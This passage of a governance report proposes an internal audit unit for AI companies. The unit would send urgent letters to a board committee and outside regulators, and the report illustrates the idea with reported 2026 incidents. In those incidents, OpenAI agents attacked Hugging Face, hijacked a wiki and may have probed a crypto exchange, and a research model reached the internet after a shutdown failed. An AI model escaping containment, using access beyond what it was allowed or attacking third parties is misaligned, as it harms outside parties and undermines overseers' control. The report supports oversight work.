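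METR's reviews are still a weak substitute for an auditor. Anthropic writes the report, chooses the reviewer and decides what to share. The review of the February report came out on May 8, more than two months later. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a review of one model can arrive when the next is approaching release.

### What the routine report would need

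Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues propose a company version of the seven-day letter or a routine audit report to an outside body. The design below is this report's own extrapolation from the rules for inspectors general, Section 10A (the securities rule that requires an outside auditor to report if the company doesn't) and METR's reviews. No AI company is known to have tried it.

The chief auditor would write the routine report and send the full text to the board's safety committee and one outside body at the same time, on the same day. Management could attach comments but not edit the report. A shorter public version would follow within a month, with a statement from the outside body about the effect of any redactions.

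The report would list every unfinished recommendation with the date it was made, every serious risk that management had accepted, and every refusal to provide information. It would also cover the auditor's disagreements with management's decisions, which Congress in 2022 stopped requiring inspectors general to report. A reader could then find an unresolved dispute without knowing which index entry to look up.

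A six-month reporting period is probably too long for an AI company. Under the deadlines for inspectors general, a finding can take 243 days to reach Congress, which is more than two release cycles of 110 days each. If the audit unit reported quarterly, with two weeks to write each report and no forwarding step, a finding from July 1 would arrive by October 14, 105 days later.

Quarterly reports would take staff away from audits, but some subjects need less frequent reports than others. Gomez and colleagues expect checks on a model's behavior to go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards, and checks on governance to stay valid for longer. The unit could update its findings on models and security every quarter and examine the board's procedures once a year.

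### Who should receive the urgent letter

The company's version of a seven-day letter, called the urgent letter here, could go to several recipients:

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Can order management to act, and may already see the company's secrets | May side with management, and then no outsider finds out |
| Trust that elects directors | Can replace directors who ignore a warning | Acts slowly, and few companies have one |
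| Regulator or attorney general | Has legal powers | May lack technical staff, or authority over the particular problem |
| Government AI institute | Has staff who understand the evidence | Usually can't order a company to do anything |

Anthropic already has a body of the second kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Schuett notes can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Developers in the United States also deal with a voluntary federal review process, but the government had not published the details when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* appeared in August 2026, so it is hard to tell whether that process could handle an urgent letter.

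The letter should go to the board committee and one outside body at the same time. For a developer in California, the best existing outside recipient is probably the state's attorney general, who can sue under the AI law SB 53. That law also protects employees responsible for the relevant risks who report to the attorney general. A technical institute could receive a copy and explain it. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so two outside recipients should be the limit.

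### When the auditor would have to write

"Particularly serious or flagrant" is too vague to work well as a trigger, but a trigger covering every unauthorized action by a model would produce far too many letters. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in one day in September 2026, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) counts dozens more since July.

A workable rule would require a letter in four situations:

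- A safeguard fails after the company has told outsiders that it relies on it.
- Management accepts a risk that could kill or seriously injure people outside the company.
- Management withholds records from the unit for more than ten business days.
- The chief auditor considers another problem equally serious.

The rule about failed safeguards depends on a written list of what the company relies on, and developers are starting to produce such lists. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run. An auditor could compare each assumption in that documentation with what actually happened.

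The chief auditor alone should decide whether a problem meets the rule. Otherwise, management could ask its lawyers for a narrow reading, as the Director of National Intelligence did in 2019.

The unit would have two business days to write the letter, starting when anyone on its staff had credible evidence. Management would then have one business day to comment. Three days isn't enough to establish every fact, so the letter should separate what the unit has confirmed from what it suspects, and the auditor should send a correction if a suspicion proves wrong. A longer deadline would produce better letters but would also give management time to talk the auditor out of sending one.

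### Getting the letter past management

Inspectors general report through the agency head largely because of a constitutional argument about the President's control over executive officials. That argument doesn't apply to a company, so the simplest way to make delivery reliable is for the chief auditor to send the letter directly. Management would see the letter one business day before it is sent.

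The alternative is to copy Section 10A. Management would forward the letter and give the auditor proof of delivery, and the auditor would send the letter if the proof didn't arrive. This is more diplomatic and lets the company admit the problem itself. But it adds a day or more, and if management didn't forward the letter, the process would work only if the auditor was willing to act against management, which is harder than sending every letter directly as a matter of routine.

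Management has a legitimate interest in what the letter reveals, so during its one day it could ask the auditor to remove specific details, such as instructions for repeating an attack. The auditor would decide whether to remove them, and the letter would describe any deletion. Management's comments would go with the letter if they were ready and separately if not. The auditor could reply to the comments, which the Inspector General Act doesn't provide for.

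### Protecting the auditor and the company's secrets

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence a formally independent audit unit. The board committee should therefore hire the chief auditor, make any decision to remove them, and set the unit's budget. The auditor shouldn't own company shares or options, because a letter that delays a product could lower their value.

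The dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 showed that requiring notice of a removal isn't enough protection. The auditor's contract could require the company to give them a year's pay if it dismissed them within 12 months of their sending a letter, except for proven misconduct. The outside recipient should also be able to interview the departing auditor. But an auditor who expected to be fired for poor work could send a letter to gain this protection. An independent arbitrator could settle such cases, though probably not quickly.

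The charter, which sets out the unit's powers, should state that the letter is an authorized disclosure. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as an example of misconduct, and without such a statement an auditor might wonder whether that covers a letter to a regulator.

Outsiders can work with very sensitive material under the right conditions. When METR (2026) investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. An urgent letter would need much less, perhaps two pages on what failed and who might be in danger. The evidence could stay in what Gomez and colleagues call a clean room, a controlled environment for examining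 sensitive material. Ninety days later, the company would publish the letter's date and general subject.

### A log of threatened letters

Inspectors general send few seven-day letters, but no one can tell whether that is because their threats to send one work, since no one records the threats. A company's audit unit could record its own from the start. Whenever the auditor told a manager, in writing or in conversation, that a letter might follow, the unit would log the date, what it had asked for, how the manager responded and whether it sent the letter.

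Suppose a year's log shows that the auditor threatened to send a letter 12 times. Managers complied after nine of the threats and refused after three, and the auditor sent one letter. The board should ask why the auditor didn't send letters after the other two refusals. If managers had quickly complied all 12 times, the absence of letters would be a much better sign.

The log would go into each quarterly report, which would also address Representative Darrell Issa's complaint that inspectors general use the threat of telling Congress as leverage. The auditor could still settle a dispute privately, but the board and the outside recipient would learn about it within the quarter. The main drawback is that managers may avoid refusing requests outright, so the unit should count a request as refused if it gets no answer within ten business days.

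### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The company had announced tighter controls on August 18, after the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring flagged the new breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

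OpenAI stopped the affected training run, later extended the pause to its most capable models, and published a technical report on September 25. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

This would have met the rule about failed safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The letter would have gone to the board's Safety and Security Committee and, under this design, to California's attorney general. It is unclear whether any state or EU rule required an incident report, because the breach caused no known injury and involved an unreleased model.

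Suppose OpenAI had an audit unit, and that it learned of the breach on Monday, September 21. The date on which an outside body had to have the letter depends on whose deadlines apply:

| Deadlines | Latest date for the outside body to receive it |
|---|---|
| Section 10A, if the auditor told the board on Monday | Tuesday, September 22, from the company, or Wednesday, September 23, from the auditor |
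| The design here | Thursday, September 24 |
| OpenAI's actual public report | Friday, September 25 |
| Inspector General Act, if the auditor wrote on Monday | Monday, September 28 |

A seven-day letter could have arrived three days after the breach became public. Even the faster versions would have gained only one to three days. OpenAI also beat its own new deadline. Four days before the breach, it had promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

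The letter's contents would have been more useful than its speed. OpenAI was fairly candid and admitted that the breach had exposed a gap in its controls, but outsiders couldn't tell whether its account was complete. The research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. Kahn wrote that it wasn't clear whether OpenAI's report covered the full extent of the latest lapses. An auditor with access to the logs could have said whether it did, or that they didn't know yet.

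The auditor could also have explained why the August improvements missed the gap and established when the wider pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development on Friday, while the 11-day count starts on Sunday. OpenAI wrote only that it had "subsequently" decided to pause the other work. If it made that decision on Friday, some of its most capable models may have kept training for days with the same gap in their controls.

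A second letter, sent just before training resumed, might have been the most valuable. OpenAI had made the restart conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. OpenAI alone judged whether it had met these conditions. The auditor could have sent the board committee one page stating whether the audit unit had seen the test results. That would have given the committee information it could act on, without the auditor needing a veto over the restart.

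The same applies to later promises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, lists sandboxes, closed-off test environments that contain models, as a safeguard during research. An auditor could test that containment without warning.

### The incident that OpenAI didn't disclose

An urgent letter would have made a bigger difference earlier in the year, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

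Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company spokesperson said its legal team had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but saw the wiki incident as more like a research finding.

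The distinction may have been sincere, but an audit unit wouldn't have had to accept it. If the unit had heard about the agents when those employees did, and the chief auditor had considered the problem serious enough, the board committee and an outside body would have known within three business days.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* only partly fixes this. Any employee can now flag a case, but the framework is voluntary. Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally go on a slower track, without the six- or 12-day deadline. Those are the cases outsiders most need to know about. An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal only to senior leadership, who may be the ones who want to keep it quiet.

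### Objections to the urgent letter

The September case supports the complaint that urgent letters would duplicate incident reports. Developers already have to report some incidents to regulators, and a company in an emergency doesn't need more paperwork. If management has already filed a report, the auditor's letter could be a single paragraph stating whether that report is accurate and complete. The full letter would be for problems that incident laws tend to miss, such as a known weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

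A harder problem is that people may stop speaking frankly to auditors. An engineer may not casually mention a doubt if it could reach an attorney general within days. The unit can reduce the damage by writing about safeguards and decisions instead of naming junior staff. AI companies also record much of what their models do, so an auditor with access to the logs depends less on what people volunteer. But those logs won't show why an executive overruled a security team. The unit would still lose some candid conversations, so the letter is worth having only if what outsiders learn from it makes up for that loss.

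False alarms are likely with a three-day deadline. An early letter may mistake a harmless test for a breach, and a public mistake could damage the company and make the auditor reluctant to send more letters. This is the best reason to keep letters confidential for the first 90 days, when a false alarm would mostly just take up some of the recipients' staff time. Experience with Section 10A suggests that failing to report is a greater danger than false alarms, since outside auditors send about five notices a year across all the companies it covers. An internal auditor may behave differently, so the board should review the four triggers after a year.

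The recipient may also have no power to act. METR could say publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but it couldn't order the company to change anything. The Chemical Safety Board withheld emails from its inspector general for months after a seven-day letter went to Congress, which has far more power than METR. It helps to send the letter to the company's board committee as well, because directors can replace executives. The charter should also require the committee to answer in writing within ten business days, with its reasons if it decides to do nothing. Even a bad answer would leave a record of who knew about the danger and when.

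### What a company can adopt alone

A board could create most of this by charter. It could set up the unit, have the chief auditor report to a committee, give the unit access to the logs, and authorize it to send letters directly to an outside body that agreed to receive them. It could start with the log of threats, which costs almost nothing.

In California, a large developer could also make the urgent letter enforceable by promising it in the risk framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such framework, written partly to meet legal requirements. A company that made this promise and then blocked a letter could face a penalty, and that risk may make companies reluctant to promise anything so specific.

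A charter can't require a regulator to read or answer the letter. It also can't give whistleblower protection to auditors SB 53 doesn't cover, such as contractors, or shield an auditor from a lawsuit by someone other than the company. Only a law could do these things or penalize an executive who obstructs the unit.

Schuett doubts that voluntary adoption will be enough, because developers shouldn't "grade their own homework", and he thinks regulation may eventually have to require internal audit. A law would also keep the unit in place after its creators leave. The Agriculture Department's first inspector general post lasted only 12 years because it existed only by a secretary's decision, and a company's board could likewise repeal the audit unit's charter at its next meeting. Until a law exists, the charter should at least require the board to tell the outside recipient 30 days before it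 weakens the unit's powers.
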